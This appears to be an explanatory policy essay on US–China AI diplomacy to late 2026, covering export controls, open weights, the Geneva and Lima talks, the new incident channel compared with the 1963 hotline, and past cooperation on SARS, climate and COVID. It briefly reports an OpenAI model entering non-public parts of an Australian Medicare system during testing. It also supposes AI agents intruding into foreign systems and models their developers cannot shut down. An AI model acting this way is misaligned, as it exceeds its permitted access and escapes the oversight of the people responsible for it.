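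An agreement between Washington and Beijing would depend on companies and governments that had not signed it. In the Megaspeed case, the American government suspected that chips designed in California had passed from a Singapore company through Malaysia. Tang reports that Malaysia's government was investigating whether anyone had re-exported the chips, and said the country would not let itself "be used to get around export controls". Malaysia could reasonably ask why it should enforce limits that two larger countries had agreed on without it.

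Companies can also put a model beyond the reach of any later agreement by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and often remove its safeguards. The superpowers could find and destroy the missiles that the INF Treaty banned, but nobody could find and delete every copy of a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. A limit on dangerous models would therefore have to apply before their release.

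A rule against publishing the most capable models would affect China more, because its companies publish most of the best open models. While they are short of chips, they have a commercial reason to do this, since people who download a model run it on their own computers. Beijing might therefore see the rule as another American trade restriction. But open weights also let each country examine the other's technology unusually closely. American and British officials could test Kimi K3's hacking ability without asking China for permission, whereas Cold War inspectors could not take home a working copy of the other side's missile.

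An international agreement can include serious inspections of private companies. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants in both the United States and China. Chemical companies helped work out how inspectors could check a plant without learning its trade secrets. But those companies had little to lose from a ban on nerve gas because they didn't sell it. A strict limit on advanced AI would restrict the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies, giving them strong reason to argue against it in Washington and Beijing.

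## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI so far?

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep talking. Neither had accepted any limit on the AI its companies could build.

### Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 the US and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Two weeks later Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials should discuss AI. A history of the dialogue, from Fudan University in Shanghai, starts with that meeting.

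American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for one day, 14 May 2024, to discuss AI. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on the chip controls at the White House, led the American delegation with a State Department colleague. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation. They issued no joint statement. The White House said afterwards that its officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said that its officials had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, and that the United Nations should be the main place for governing the technology. Neither delegation could settle the other's complaint at the meeting, and they held no second round while Biden was in office.

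The two governments found it easier to agree at the UN. In March 2024 China co-sponsored a non-binding American resolution on safe AI, even though it contained a good deal about human rights. That July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution, also non-binding, on helping poorer countries develop AI.

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published this in almost the same words. It was an easy promise to make, because the United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022 and no government is known to have wanted a computer to launch its missiles. It also covers only the final decision, so a president could still order a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack. Even so, it was the first time the two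 leaders had agreed on something specific that AI should not do, and they did so only four months after China had suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.

Washington and Beijing agreed on almost nothing new about AI in the first year of Trump's second term. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and the United States refused. Vice President Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes. In July China proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. Two months later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control the technology.

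### From Beijing to Washington

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Kratsios alleged in a White House memo that Chinese groups were stealing the most advanced American AI on a huge scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The two leaders still agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not say what the talks would cover or who would hold them. In *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments published by Stanford's DigiChina project, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

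AI also came up in August at a "Track 1.5" meeting in Beijing, where officials joined private experts. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) lists AI, healthcare and food security among the subjects on which participants wanted more cooperation. The Communist Party's International Department, which manages the Party's relations with foreign political parties, was the Chinese host and worked with the Asia Society, an American non-profit. The published summary is about trade and trust rather than political systems.

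Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng then discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that economic officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns. China's commerce ministry later described the AI discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

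Diplomats and security officials had handled AI in Geneva, but the officials who negotiate tariffs were now at least partly responsible for it. One advantage is that Bessent and He meet often and have reached agreements before. But the change also makes it easier to trade promises about AI safety for access to chips, a trade several American specialists had warned against.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days and produced the most substantial agreement so far. According to the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The White House called these the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".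 The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government kept saying "AI". The difference is probably harmless while everyone knows what Trump means, but it could matter later. Researchers use the term much more narrowly, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing incident could say that the system involved was not super intelligence.

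The Chinese foreign ministry also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described the ministry's one-page statement as light on details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the AP that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders.

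Trump and Xi spoke about AI very differently during the visit. Xi said they had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Earlier that month, he had told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

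Xi did not propose a cap on training or a ban on any kind of system, so the United States was not refusing a Chinese offer of limits. His foreign ministry had also just dismissed the American companies' call for a slowdown. A leader whose country trails in computing power risks little by calling for caution when he knows that the leader of the country ahead will say no. Xi's words are still useful because other governments can hold him to them.

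### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an American audience that, in the new dialogue, the two governments would compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times. He said they were also setting up a direct channel for alerts, but that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. Beijing's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), so only the American side had made this part of the agenda public.

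Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump said that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The remark was friendly, but a personal relationship is an awkward basis for a channel that has to work under their successors.

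The next day, in a television interview reported by AsiaOne, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He called this an important result and said competition over AI would not affect it.

Bessent's two phrases describe different rules. A drone that loses its radio link and picks its own target would break a rule about "any" military decision, but perhaps not one about "major" actions. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi had promised over nuclear weapons, since an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is involved in the decision but does not control it. But Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, including operations that armed forces conduct every week.

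The Chinese account is much less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination against AI safety risks and repeats his call for human control, but the article does not mention military decisions. Chinese officials may have thought a passing exchange between the leaders was not worth recording, or Bessent may have read a military meaning into Xi's usual phrase about human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing confirms the understanding, it is safer to treat it as an American description of a conversation than as an agreement.

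Another reported result is similarly doubtful. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's account does not mention such an agreement, and Bessent did not use the phrase "minimum guardrails" when he listed the trip's achievements.

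Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin that nuclear war must never be fought. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and planned no arms-control talks. Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

By November 17, the governments had announced no separate date for the AI exchange due that month, and neither Bessent nor Xinhua had described a separate session for it at the summit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but the unfinished business that officials have described for that meeting is about tariffs. In Shenzhen, the two leaders also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for US–China relations. It could set a schedule for the AI dialogue, but they have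 not said whether it will.

### The incident channel and the 1963 hotline

Journalists quickly compared the new channel to the Cold War hotline. The comparison is fair in one respect, since both let rivals send a warning without giving up anything else. The table also includes a less famous 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents. That agreement is the closer precedent because the new channel is also supposed to carry news of accidents.

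| | Hotline, 1963 | Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | The two heads of government | The two governments, mainly over the hotline | Not announced |
| What triggers it | An emergency, as either leader judges it | An unexplained or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon, or unidentified objects on warning systems | A "serious incident", not defined |
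| What follows an alert | Staff deliver the message promptly to the other leader | The weapon's owner tries to make it harmless | Not announced |
| Technical arrangements | Published in an annex, down to the cable route | Those of the hotline | Not announced |
| Verification | None | None | None announced |

The missing threshold looks less serious beside the US–Soviet hotline, which did not have one either. Kennedy and Khrushchev left each leader to decide what counted as an emergency, but they settled who would receive a message and how it would get there, and operators at both ends tested the line every hour, day and night. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether a warning about AI would go to the Treasury, the Pentagon or the White House, or who would read it in Beijing if it arrived overnight. With the planned military memorandum, officials would also have to decide which of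 two new channels to use if, for example, an AI agent got into a power station that also supplied a naval base.

Letting leaders decide when to use the channel also worked better for missiles than it would for AI. An American president in 1963 could find out from his own generals where his missiles were. With AI, a company is likely to know first, and it may not tell anyone for some time. In June 2026, during an internal training and testing exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government did not hear about the incident until September. If the system had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the White House might not have known in June that it had anything to report through its new channel.

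A shared list of triggers would help, because each government could then require its companies to report the same things. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common idea of how to respond, which makes the mistaken retaliation that Xiao fears more likely. Washington and Beijing could adapt the 1971 agreement by promising to report any AI agent that has entered systems in the other country without permission, and any model that its developer can no longer shut down. The country whose company built the agent or model would then have to try to stop it.

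Even a prompt warning might not reassure the country receiving it. Radar can show where a missile came from, but investigators may need weeks to trace an intrusion, and spies have good reason to call a failed operation an accident. If Washington told Beijing that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese bank's systems by mistake, Chinese officials would want evidence, such as records of the agent's instructions. American officials and the company involved would probably hesitate to share these. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could begin with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, but he warns that distrust may hinder even that.

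The channel still has some value, because it is quick to set up and can improve with use. Washington and Moscow took eight years to get from the hotline to the accidents agreement, and sixteen more to set up permanently staffed centres for exchanging notices of missile launches. But a channel for reporting accidents does not make them less likely, and nothing Washington and Beijing have agreed so far would require a company in either country to build its AI differently.

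### Political systems or the wish to lead?

There is only weak evidence that the rivalry over political systems kept the two governments from agreeing on AI. If it had, they should have got further once Washington stopped talking about democracy and autocracy. Under Biden, who described the rivalry in those terms, they held the Geneva talks and made the promise about nuclear weapons. Under Trump, they agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel. The second pair is perhaps a little more practical, but AI also became far more capable between 2024 and 2026, and public alarm about it grew. Those changes could explain the difference even if ideology played no part.

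The two governments came closest to openly arguing about values in Geneva, when the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI. They did not say publicly what misuse they meant, but it could have included surveillance of Chinese citizens as well as hacking or disinformation. The Chinese reply was about export restrictions. In their public accounts of the later meetings, neither government cited the other's political system as a reason for failing to agree.

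Evidence that both governments want to lead in AI is much easier to find. Trump gave that wish as his reason for resisting guardrails. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. The Chinese government objects to export controls because they hold its companies back. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very hard for them to take aggressive action together.

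The two governments have agreed on things that leave their political systems alone, so the record suggests that ideology has not been the main obstacle to modest agreements. It doesn't show whether ideology would block an ambitious one, because nobody has officially proposed an agreement that would test the Communist Party's secrecy, such as letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Ideology could also lead the United States to object. Congress might well refuse to let Chinese officials inspect an American laboratory because of who governs China.

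### When danger was not enough

Washington and Beijing have had mixed results in dealing with shared dangers before. When SARS broke out in southern China in late 2002, officials there hid how far it had spread. The following April, China's leadership changed course and dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. The outbreak killed nearly 800 people worldwide. Afterwards the two countries cooperated closely for years, and the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stationed experts in Beijing and helped train Chinese disease investigators. China was as much a one-party state then as now, but it was much weaker, and few Americans thought they were racing it.

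On climate change, Barack Obama and Xi announced national targets together in November 2014, which helped bring about the Paris Agreement a year later. Each country chose its own target, so neither had to make a sacrifice that depended on trusting the other. Cooperation then rose and fell for reasons unrelated to the warming, which continued throughout. Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement, Biden brought it back, and Trump ordered another withdrawal on his first day back in office in 2025. China broke off climate talks in 2022 because of a visit to Taiwan and resumed them the following year.

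COVID-19 is the most discouraging case. It killed at least seven million people by official counts, and probably far more, so the danger was clearly real. A Reuters investigation found in March 2020 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in China by more than two-thirds by the time the pandemic began. Trump blamed the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. In 2021 Beijing rejected a World Health Organization plan for a second study of the virus's origins that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

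Rivalry made the quarrel over Covid-19 worse, but the Chinese Communist Party's fear for its own authority did damage before the quarrel began. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease, for spreading rumours. Local officials played down the outbreak for weeks. A channel for reporting AI incidents would also depend on local officials. Someone in a Chinese company would have to tell one that a model had got out of control, and that official would have to pass the news up before anyone in Beijing could decide whether to warn Washington.
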